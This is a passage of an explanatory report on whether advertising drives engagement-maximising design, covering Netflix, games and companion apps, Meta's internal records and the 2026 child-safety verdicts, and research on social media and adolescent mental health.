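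This changes if the user underestimates the harm. If the feature does her $6 of harm a month and she notices only $2 of it, the free service is worth $2 to her and the paid one $3. The argument then depends on how much harm people fail to notice, which neither the experiment nor the simulations measured. An experiment on a small share of users also can't detect the higher product prices in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because people with and without ads shop in the same market.

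In theory, advertising can lower quality even at companies that also charge fees. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) models a platform with several plans, such as a newspaper that gives some articles to everyone and the rest only to subscribers. Putting more articles in the free plan brings in ad revenue but gives keen readers less reason to subscribe, especially if the articles are good. When ads become more profitable, the newspaper gives away more articles. Good articles then reduce its subscription revenue more, so it invests less in quality. Ichihashi and colleagues note that an earlier model gave the opposite result for platforms with both kinds of revenue, but it assumed that all consumers were alike.

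Charging a fee doesn't always make a platform's content less extreme. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model a platform whose users all dislike posts more extreme than their own. In the model, a subscription-funded platform always benefits from better technology for detecting extreme posts, while an advertising-funded one may not. Subscription-funded platforms also end up with less extreme content than advertising-funded ones when both remove posts. But they have more extreme content when neither removes anything, because moderate users get the least out of an unmoderated platform and are the first to leave when it starts charging.

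### Streaming, games and companion apps

Netflix is a good test because little of its revenue comes from advertising. It expects about $3 billion from ads in 2026, out of about $51 billion in revenue, according to its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). It still works hard on its recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender system while the other received every update.

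Even before it started selling ads in 2022, Netflix played the next episode automatically after five seconds unless the viewer turned this off, and it still does. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested the effect on 76 fairly heavy users in the United States, half of whom turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Turning it off reduced their viewing by 21 minutes per day and shortened their sessions by 17 minutes. The time between episodes rose by only about 24 seconds, so a brief pause seems to be enough for some people to stop. The study was small, and its participants were adults who had never turned autoplay off before and knew they were changing the setting. They were also divided on whether turning it off was worth the inconvenience. Still, Netflix charged a flat fee and made a feature standard that substantially increased viewing.

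The reason is probably retention. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* describes engagement as "one proxy" for the health of the business and says that satisfied members stay longer and recommend the service to others. Netflix has reason to expect that someone who watches every evening won't cancel.

Netflix can make more money without much more viewing. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 13% higher than a year earlier, while viewing in the first half of the year grew 2%, to 97 billion hours. Netflix told shareholders that "not all hours are equal" and gave live events as an example. They take up just over 5% of its content spending and about 1% of viewing time, but they accounted for six of its ten best days for new sign-ups in five years. Netflix has a motive to play down hours, since its viewing is growing slowly, and it is also cutting its viewing reports from two a year to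 one. But if it earned money only by the minute watched, it would have little reason to spend so much on live events.

Extra viewing can even reduce revenue from subscription fees. *The Effect of Binge-Watching on the Subscription of Video on Demand* (Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2020) reports two randomised experiments run with a telecommunications company. In the first, some households got a free television channel and others got the same channel plus access to past episodes. Only the second group became less likely to subscribe afterwards, by about 10%, and the researchers traced the drop to binge-watching. In the second experiment, households got three free months of a streaming service that normally cost $9.50 a month. Binge-watchers were again less likely to pay for it afterwards, apparently because they had run out of things they wanted to see.

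In the experiment, sending people text messages recommending particular shows removed the drop in subscriptions, so the company had an alternative to discouraging binges. People also said they would pay $7.10 more for a favourite show if they could have every episode at once, so clearly many of them like to binge. The lesson may not carry over to social media, because users keep adding posts and a heavy user never reaches the end. A subscription-funded social network would lack one of the reasons a streaming company has to care how fast people watch.

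Companies that sell in-app purchases in games earn money from players, but they still have an incentive to keep them playing. Some games sell loot boxes, which contain random virtual items. If a feature keeps someone playing for another 300 minutes and leads her to spend $3 more on loot boxes, the company gains as much as the advertising-funded firm in the earlier example. Ichihashi and Kim cite a study that found a correlation between loot boxes and problem gambling in adults, though this could be because gamblers like loot boxes. They also mention that in 2003, a year before Facebook existed, Thailand banned young people from playing online games at night, so the worry about children and absorbing software is older than advertising-funded feeds.

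Companies that sell companion chatbots for a flat monthly fee probably have incentives closer to Netflix's. Another hour of conversation brings in no revenue and adds to the company's computing bill, so the company has little reason to prolong a chat for its own sake. But someone who has become attached to a companion is unlikely to cancel, so the company has a motive to encourage attachment, whether or not it is good for the user. If the company also sells extras during conversations or adds advertising, longer conversations can bring in revenue too.

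### How much is due to advertising?

Nobody has measured what would happen without advertising, but the comparison with Netflix suggests that companies would still use personalised ranking, autoplay and constant experiments. Wanting to keep subscribers is reason enough to use all of them, and with so many subscribers, even small improvements are worthwhile. Netflix has over 325 million paid memberships and earns roughly $150 a year from each, so a change that kept one member in a thousand from leaving would bring in about $50 million a year.

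Advertising pays a company for every minute people stay, including the minutes after they have got what they came for. In the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, a subscription-funded company needs the visit as a whole to be worthwhile but gains nothing when the user stays too long, while an advertising-funded company gains from both the worthwhile visit and the extra minutes. If the last minutes of a session do most of the harm, advertising could be responsible for a large share of the harm even if it explains only a small share of a product's design. Competition probably makes this worse when people have little time to spare, but mainly for companies that earn more when people stay longer.

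The important distinction is whether revenue grows with use. Revenue from social feed ads and loot boxes grows with use, but a flat fee stays the same. Search advertising revenue depends more on what people are looking for than on how long they stay. Replacing ads with in-app purchases might therefore achieve nothing. A flat fee would probably reduce the pressure to increase time spent, but companies would still have a reason to keep subscribers from cancelling.

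Paid tiers without ads could provide better evidence. If companies gave paying users a feed with fewer features that prolong a visit, that would suggest advertising had been shaping the free one. An identical feed would be weaker evidence that advertising wasn't the cause, because a company might keep a single feed to avoid the cost of designing a second. If only about 17% of users paid, as in the Facebook simulations, the company would still have good reason to design its feed for the other 83%.

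## What do company records and trials show about choices affecting children?

Economic models can show what a company stands to gain from keeping people online, but we need the company's own records to learn what its managers knew or decided. Lawsuits in the United States have made some of these records public, mostly Meta's. The fullest account is *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued it that August in a case about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. It draws on internal reports, presentations and chats going back to 2018.

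### Four choices at Meta

Meta's researchers knew by May 2020 that notifications brought teenagers back to Instagram. A presentation from that month, based on neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's product studies, described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens". It added that teenagers' appetite for novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable", because the part of the brain that would restrain it is still maturing. One graphic indicated that sending fewer notifications would lead to fewer sessions and then less time spent. In August 2022, another presentation reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use, and that 7.4% were on the app at hours when most people would be losing sleep.

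The judgment doesn't mention anyone at Meta proposing in those years to silence notifications at night, or a manager refusing. It records that Meta offered its own limits on notifications during the trial, which Biedscheid found "compelling". He ordered the company to send under-18s in New Mexico no notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours, except for urgent alerts and messages from people they are connected to. So Meta knew in 2020 that such limits would reduce use, had evidence of lost sleep in 2022, and was willing to accept limits by 2026 at the latest. No document in the judgment gives engagement as the reason for the delay, though it is the obvious explanation.

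Several witnesses described an internal Meta report from 2018 that called autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like". Meta kept both features, and New Mexico's First Judicial District Court records no internal reason for keeping them. When Judge Biedscheid declined to ban them, he reasoned that Meta's rivals use the same features and that taking them away from Meta alone could threaten its viability. Harris had made much the same argument to his colleagues at Google in 2013. But Biedscheid was explaining why he limited a remedy, and his reasoning doesn't show what Meta's managers were thinking in 2018.

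The evidence on ranking is more direct. A presentation from June 2023 said that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", the parts of the scoring formula that predict responses such as likes and comments. It also said that teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults. "Integrity" is the industry's word for keeping abuse and harmful material off a platform. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles that Meta had replaced its goals for time spent with goals for usefulness. The presentation doesn't directly contradict him, because a formula can reward likes and comments without a target for time spent, but it is hard to reconcile with a feed built around usefulness.

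Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on recommendation algorithms, listed things Meta could have done instead, such as asking users more often what they value or measuring value over the long run. He had found that very short experiments were "the common practice at Meta". Such experiments are the most likely to miss the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a feed keeps people coming back until shortly before they give up on it. Meta may have had an innocent reason for the way it ranked posts for teenagers, since engineers have little besides clicks to work with if few teenagers answer surveys. The judgment doesn't settle whether that was the reason.

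The worst case is Instagram's account suggestions to adults. In June 2019, Meta found in tests that people who followed children's accounts received suggestions for more of them, and that 26% of the accounts recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking contacts between adults and minors. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which have built-in protections for under-18s, in September 2024 (PPC Land, 2026). The judgment doesn't describe what Meta changed in between, but in 2026 Biedscheid still thought it necessary to order Meta never to recommend a minor's account to an adult stranger.

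This result could have happened without anyone intending it, because a system that predicts which accounts a person will engage with treats an adult's interest in children like an interest in cycling unless someone programs it not to. The usual argument about whether users know what is good for them also doesn't apply here, because the person who engaged was not the person at risk.

The records leave little doubt that Meta tuned its apps to increase engagement among teenagers as well as adults, and that its researchers had found signs of harm. They contain much less evidence about how Meta made specific decisions. The judgment describes almost no case in which a manager rejected an employee's proposed safeguard because it would reduce use. The case against Meta relies more on witnesses for evidence of such decisions.

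### Béjar and Mosseri in Oakland

From 2009 to 2015, Arturo Béjar led a Facebook engineering team that worked on protecting users, and from 2019 to 2021 he advised Instagram's wellbeing team. In August 2026 he testified in a federal court in Oakland, where four states were trying the first part of a lawsuit that 29 states had brought against Meta. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his view that Meta consistently put profits ahead of safety. He said Meta designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this was bad for their mental wellbeing. He told the jury that if people step away from the product, Meta is "not going to make any money".

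That remark fits an advertising business better than a subscription one. Béjar also observed Instagram closely when Meta's researchers were writing about notifications and contacts with adults. But he left before the 2022 and 2023 presentations, so he is a weaker witness to how managers responded to them.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified late on 25 August and defended Meta's record on child safety and privacy. The next day the states announced a $17 billion settlement. The trial ended before Zuckerberg could testify, and the jury did not have to decide between Béjar's and Mosseri's accounts.

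### The Los Angeles verdict

A Los Angeles jury reached a decision on 25 March 2026 in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M. According to The Washington Times (2026), she testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She blamed push notifications, beauty filters and recommended content for her depression, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia. MLex reports that Snap and TikTok, which she had also sued, settled before the trial.

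The jurors answered seven questions about each company. On Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the first two ask whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five are about warnings:

- whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way
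- whether it knew, or should have known, that users would not realise this
- whether it failed to warn them adequately
- whether a reasonable company would have warned them
- whether the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.

The jury answered yes to all seven, and gave the same answers about Google's video service on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. Meta's total of $4.2 million is about what it earned from advertising every 11 minutes in 2025. The case matters more for its bearing on the similar claims still pending. The Washington Times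 counted over 1,600 plaintiffs in the consolidated action. If Meta had to pay each of them as much, it would owe about $6.7 billion, which is less than two weeks of its advertising revenue.

The companies' lawyers blamed K.G.M.'s difficult home life and the effects of the pandemic, according to CafeMom's *Instagram, YouTube Found Liable in Lawsuit*. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta said teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and that Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. The jurors could have agreed that her home life did her a lot of harm and still found against the companies, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only one, or even the largest.

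The jurors also didn't have to decide how Instagram affects the average teenager. Suppose an app seriously harms one teenager in a thousand and leaves the rest slightly better off. Among 10 million teenage users, 10,000 could each deserve to win a suit like K.G.M.'s, even though the average effect might be zero or positive. The question about danger to minors comes closest to a general finding, but a product can be dangerous to minors without harming most of those who use it, as a swimming pool is to small children. The size of the award doesn't measure harm either. One juror told reporters that the jury wanted the companies "to feel it".

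Meta and Google asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, but the judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). MLex reported after the verdict that eight more test trials were still to come in Los Angeles.

### The New Mexico verdict

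The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law. Fortune (2026) reports that the jurors found Meta had made false or misleading statements and unfairly exploited children's vulnerability and inexperience. The main allegation was that Meta hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and the platforms' effects on children's mental health.

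The sum is 75,000 violations multiplied by the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. The judge had told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The 75,000 is therefore an estimate of how many young people Meta misled, whether or not they were harmed. Anyone who was harmed but had known the risks would not be counted.

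Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He concluded that they were and ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people. In this decision he did consider harm across the state. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court accepted an expert's estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. The estimate covers all social media, including platforms teenagers use more than Meta's. It comes mainly from a 2023 survey, so its accuracy depends on how well the expert adjusted for other things that might make heavy users unhappy.

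Meta's experts told Judge Biedscheid that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies together with testimony from doctors, teachers and others. That is a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, where the judge must rule one way or the other and a cause need only contribute to the harm. It is less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because psychiatrists see the teenagers who are doing badly and head teachers hear about the posts that started fights.

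Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the August ruling, according to Tech Policy Press. New Mexico's attorney general told Good Morning America (2026) that he expected the appeals to take months or years. In October, a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. That order adds nothing to the evidence about children, because it was for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, as Hendricks (2026) explains in *'No corporation is too powerful'*.

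### How fair are the documents to Meta?

Lawyers choose exhibits to win cases, and a few slides from a very large company can give a false picture of it. Zuckerberg made this complaint about the 2018 presentation on recruiting "tweens". It is also somewhat perverse to penalise a company for its own research. If Meta had never studied late-night use, there would have been no slide about it. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

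Still, the complaint is only partly convincing. The judgment lists the presentation on late-night use as a defence exhibit, so the state's lawyers did not select all the evidence. Context could change what a slide about notifications meant to the people in the room, but it is hard to imagine any that would make the finding about groomers look better.

Meta's better defense is that it has since changed its products, sometimes in ways that must reduce engagement. By the reasoning in its own 2020 graphic, a teenager who gets no notifications at night will spend less time on Instagram. Biedscheid credited Meta with "significant improvements" in protecting adolescents, but noted that it had made them during the lawsuit, which New Mexico filed in December 2023, nine months before Instagram launched Teen Accounts. The timing suggests that Meta will give up some engagement for children's safety when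 it is under legal pressure, but doesn't show what it would do without that pressure. Ortutay reports that child safety experts and some former employees consider the features little more than window dressing.

### Is a feed a product or a publication?

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick calls Meta a terrible company but argues that both verdicts threaten every website that carries other people's posts. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs got around it by suing over design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram with all the same features but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked, so the harm must come from the content. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman,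 who says that arranging other people's posts is an editorial decision and that the line between design and publishing "seems illusory".

The thought experiment correctly shows that design can't do harm without content, but design can still make a difference. Netflix viewers who turned off autoplay watched less, although the catalogue stayed the same. Similarly, a bar without drinks would do no harm, but we still regulate closing times. Masnick's argument is stronger for ranking, where it is very hard to separate the choice of what to show from how to show it. His concern about small websites also remains valid, since a forum that sorts posts by date has made a design choice too, and can't afford a seven-week trial to defend it.

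Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the state was suing over design and not over users' posts. But he refused the state's request to order changes to the recommendation algorithms, partly because he thought an order about how Meta displays content would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He gave similar reasons for not restricting autoplay and endless scrolling. He was willing to restrict notifications and to hide "like" counts from under-18s by default, because neither change alters the posts.

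Other courts have been less cautious about feeds. PPC Land reports that the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not shield Meta from the state's claims about design. The day before Biedscheid's ruling, a federal judge in California found that feeds that algorithms select for minors are not protected speech.

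## Does engagement-driven social media harm young people?

The juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe could find against Meta without deciding what its apps do to an average teenager. Researchers have tried to measure that, but they have asked three different questions, and people often quote the answer to one as if it settled another:

- Are young people worse off for having social media than they would be without it?
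- Among those who have it, does spending more time on it make them worse off?
- Does a feed tuned for engagement make them worse off than a different feed on the same platform would?

Only the last is directly about engagement optimisation. If teenagers would be just as unhappy with a feed sorted by date, social media could be doing a lot of harm without the business model causing much of it.

### Having access

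Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which gave economists a natural experiment. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, according to a summary by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. Braghieri's team proposed that this happened because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so a ranking algorithm can't have caused much of the effect.

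Haidt and Rausch (2026), of New York University, argue in *Social media is harming adolescents* that social media is a major cause of young people's distress. They cite similar studies of high-speed internet, reporting that mental health got worse as broadband spread in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, most of all among girls and young women. But broadband also brings games, pornography and television, so these studies are weaker evidence about social media than the Facebook one. One American study instead found that mental health improved with broadband, and the researchers thought this was because broadband had helped the local economy. If broadband can affect mental health through jobs, the other studies' results may also reflect more than social media.

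Experiments in which people leave Facebook have found effects about as large as those of its arrival. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes the best known, which Hunt Allcott and colleagues published in 2020. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a random half of the 61% who had asked for less than $102 to do it. The people who left became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed, though they knew less about politics. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the overall gain in well-being at 0.09 standard deviations, and at about 0.06 in a second experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran before the 2020 election.

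The participants were adults, and the first experiment left out the people who valued Facebook most. Quitting a platform may also fail to reverse the effects of joining it. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of a girl who has learned over two years to compare herself with influencers. Three weeks without the app may do little to break that habit, even though a new user might pick it up in the same time.

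### What a tenth of a standard deviation means

All these estimates are close to 0.1 SD. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment on toxic posts, a change of 0.16 SD in depressive symptoms was about one point on a 27-point scale, so 0.1 SD is about 0.6 points. A person's score rises by one point if they answer that they slept badly on "more than half the days" instead of "several days". Most people wouldn't notice a change of 0.1 SD in themselves.

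A small average increase in symptoms can mean that many more teenagers need help. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve and 10% of teenagers have symptoms bad enough to need help. If everyone's symptoms worsen by 0.1 standard deviations, the share rises to 11.9%. In a country with 10 million teenagers, that is about 190,000 more who need help, although no doctor could identify which ones they are.

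The same average could also come from a few teenagers who are badly affected. If one in ten got worse by a full SD and the rest didn't change, the average would still be 0.1 SD, and the share needing help would rise to 12.9%. A full SD is about six points on the questionnaire, a change that a family would probably notice.

### Spending more time

The Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. They reported spending an average of 4.3 hours a day on social media.

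Young people who use social media heavily tend to be less happy. Haidt and Rausch cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in which those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than one. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed a survey of over 270,000 teenagers aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. The girls who were most satisfied with their lives used social media for less than an hour a day. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first. A lonely 14-year-old, for example, may spend the evening on TikTok because nobody has invited her out.

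In cohort studies, researchers question the same children year after year, so they can at least establish the order of events. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* draws on a group that researchers in Melbourne have surveyed annually since 2012. Among teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day, about six more in every hundred had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than one hour. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* reports that, among 2,350 London pupils, those who used social networks for over three hours a day at 11 or 12 had 47% higher odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15 than those who used them for half an hour or less.

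Heavy users may differ from light users in ways that questionnaires miss, so some researchers compare each child with themselves at other times. HealthDay's *Higher social media use tied to subsequent depressive symptoms in youth* (2025) describes an American study of this kind, which followed 11,876 children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use went up, depressive symptoms tended to be higher afterwards. But according to the technology newsletter Platformer, researchers in Manchester tested whether changes in a teenager's use predicted changes in emotional difficulties the following year, and found no effect for boys or girls. It isn't clear why the results differ, though the American children were younger at the start, which may matter.

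*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) pooled up to 153 studies that followed children over time. The correlation between social media use and later depression was 0.09, so children whose use was one standard deviation above the mean later had depressive symptoms averaging about 0.09 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation was weaker when a clinician or researcher assessed the symptoms than when children described their own. Only about a fifth of the estimates adjusted for how well children were doing at the start. In the rest, a child who was already depressed and already a heavy user would look like one whose social media use had caused depression.

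Randomised trials avoid that problem. Haidt and Rausch rely on a pooled analysis of 32 trials with 5,544 participants, in which cutting down on social media reduced depression by 0.19 SD and anxiety by 0.28 SD. However, Felton notes that such trials typically last one to three weeks and recruit adults. The participants also know they have cut down, and can guess what the researchers hope to hear. Studies without random assignment are even weaker. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, people aged 18 to 24 could choose whether to take a week off social media. Several psychologists said in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) that this design allowed for bias.

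There is less evidence about younger teenagers. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes an experiment that briefly interrupted teenagers when they opened a social media app. The most effective versions cut daily use by more than a third, and the teenagers' reported wellbeing and sense of connection did not fall. They seem to have lost little by skipping those visits, but the result doesn't show that they gained anything.

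Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes a British government-funded pilot with 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17. For a month, some limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some gave up social media between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., and some deleted the apps. Many reported better sleep, mood and concentration. But the researchers relied on interviews, and some participants switched to a rule they found easier, so the pilot can't show that the limits caused these improvements.

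A trial in Bradford should provide much better evidence. Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, is running it with Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford study. According to the ISRCTN registry's *The IRL Trial* (2026), researchers will randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15. In half of them, a phone app will limit social media to an hour a day and block it overnight for six weeks, while in the others it will only record use. Because whole year groups take part, many of a pupil's friends will cut down at the same time. The main outcome is anxiety. The trial runs until May 2027 and has no results yet.

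### A feed tuned for engagement

Trials in which people cut down on social media don't separate the effects of the feed from those of the rest of the platform, because a teenager who deletes Instagram loses her friends' messages along with the recommended videos. The X experiment did separate them and found no significant effect on wellbeing, but its participants were adults. Hiding toxic posts, one kind of content that holds attention, made adults' mental health worse.

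Engagement optimisation could still do harm by increasing the time young people spend on social media. The algorithmic feed on X raised engagement by 0.14 SD. If Teague and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 between social media use and depressive symptoms were entirely causal, that much extra use would worsen symptoms by about 0.013 SD (0.14 × 0.09). None of these studies could detect an effect that small.

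This estimate is very rough and could easily be too low. Companies make such changes year after year, and the calculation gives every minute the same weight, although a minute at one in the morning probably does more damage than a minute on the bus.

### A major cause of distress, or a minor one?

Haidt and Rausch separate the claim that social media isn't safe for adolescents from the claim that its spread in the early 2010s substantially contributed to the later rise in teenage depression and anxiety in many Western countries. They ask readers to judge the first claim on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil trial, because making children wait until 16 to use social media would do little harm if it turned out to be safe.

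Part of their case for the first claim rests on direct harms such as sextortion, cyberbullying and exposure to violence, rather than on statistics about mood. They say they know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents suffer these harms each year. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 61% of teenagers had seen violent content on social media, down from 70% a year earlier. These harms are a good reason to make platforms safer for children, even if the average effect on depression is zero.

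Much of the argument about depression is over whether to combine it with other measures of wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch discuss a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues that found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and a broad measure of wellbeing, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. People can feel more connected and more anxious at once, and a single average score would hide both changes.

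The psychologist Chris Ferguson averaged 27 experiments and found that cutting down on social media had a benefit of 0.088 standard deviations (SD), with a margin of error that included zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he mixed longer breaks with breaks of a day or two, which may cause something like withdrawal. When other researchers split his data, breaks of under a week left people 0.175 SD worse off and longer ones left them 0.156 SD better off, which is still a modest improvement. Separating short breaks from long ones is sensible, but researchers can re-sort studies in many ways after seeing the results, and some of those ways will favour their side by chance.

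Responding to Teague and colleagues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis*, Ferguson said that screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes. The arithmetic is right, since squaring the correlation of 0.09 gives 0.8%. But a factor can explain less than 1% of the differences between people and still push many of them over a threshold, as in the example of the 10 million teenagers. Teague and colleagues say the effects are comparable to those of physical inactivity and poor diet. Ferguson's stronger point is that most of the studies failed to correct for earlier problems or family troubles, so even 1% may be too high.

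Candice Odgers, another psychologist, has argued that the influence mainly runs the other way, with young people who already have mental health problems using social media more or differently. Haidt and Rausch say that the three studies she cited don't show this, and that earlier anxiety and depression did not predict later use in data from a large American cohort. Orben told the Science Media Centre that Teague and colleagues' results don't prove that social media causes harm but do strengthen the case that it might, and that action to protect children is necessary.

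Both sides can cite plenty of research. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources. Andrew Przybylski has long been sceptical of claims of large harm, but his finding makes it harder for either side to say that the research as a whole supports its view.

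The claim about the 2010s is harder to establish. In the example where 10% of teenagers needed help, doubling that share would take a shift of 0.44 SD, and a shift of 0.1 SD would account for only about a fifth of the increase. International comparisons are also a problem for the claim. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *Executive summary*, note that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe, but elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common there. In 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 are happier than they were twenty years ago, according to the World Happiness Report (2026). Haidt and Rausch answer with surveys of 15-year-olds, whose life satisfaction fell between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories. Those surveys cover fewer places and only three years, but they focus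 on teenagers, the age group the claim is about.

Felton offers the best reply to the argument that the effects are small. A trial measures what happens when one person quits while her friends keep using social media. But the claim about the 2010s is that social media changed teenage life for everyone, including those who never joined. Non-users may still see posts on a friend's phone, catch a friend's low mood, or miss parties arranged online. If so, a trial could find almost no benefit from quitting even though everyone would be much better off if social media had never spread.

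This could be true, but if so, trials of individuals are weak evidence for either side. Evidence would have to come from whole communities, as it does in the Facebook study, where entire colleges got access at about the same time. That study found an effect of 0.085 SD, no larger than the effects in experiments on individuals. But few students in 2005 had Facebook on their phones, and they were older than the teenagers Haidt worries about. The Bradford trial should help, though six weeks of using social media less can't undo the effects of years of use.

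### Which children, and what they would lose

The effects are probably larger for girls, though not every study finds this. In the British data that Haidt and Rausch cite, girls who used social media for more than five hours a day were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who used it for less than one. The Melbourne researchers estimated that the risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13, and Teague and colleagues found a stronger correlation with depression at 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11. This gives some support to the claim that children are more vulnerable than adults, but none of these studies compared children with adults.

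Hours of use may also be a poor guide to which children are in trouble. *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health*, a review of studies that followed young people over time, distinguishes intensive use from problematic use, in which someone struggles to stop. Intensive use was not consistently linked to poor mental health. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi says that "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for most young users.

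Some distressed young people benefit from cutting down on social media. In one of the trials Haidt and Rausch describe, researchers asked some of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. This group's depression and anxiety fell and their sleep improved, compared with those who carried on as usual.

Teenagers also report benefits from social media. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 74% of American teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel they had people to support them through tough times. Haidt and Rausch reply that many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. Their point is fair if the only question is whether social media is safe, but a parent deciding whether to take it away also needs to know what the child would lose.

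In Savanta's interviews, one parent said that her child's friends planned their whole weekend in Snapchat groups on a Thursday or Friday night. Other young people used TikTok to revise for exams or cheer themselves up. Participants who deleted their apps lost the most contact with friends, although many adapted by texting, calling or meeting in person.

Teenagers' own accounts are most consistent about sleep. Half the girls in the Pew survey said social media harmed their sleep. In the British pilot, the overnight curfew produced the most consistent reports of better sleep, and families were more likely to want to keep it than the other two rules. It also left daytime use almost unchanged, so teenagers could keep most of what they valued. If lost sleep causes much of the harm, a rule about the time of day could do more good than a larger cut in total hours.

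### Why people stay

After four happier weeks without Facebook, the typical participant in Allcott's first experiment still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month, down from $100 at the start. Sunstein suggests that people may have stuck close to their first answer, failed to notice a small improvement, or thought that keeping up with friends and politics was worth being slightly less happy.

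Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested another explanation, that people stay because everyone else does. They asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month, using real money to encourage honest answers. Haidt and Rausch give the averages as $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students were asked to suppose that most others at their college would give it up too, the average fell below zero, meaning that on average they would pay to have most students at their college, themselves included, off the platform.

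An invented example shows how both answers can make sense:

| | Value to one student, per month |
|---|---|
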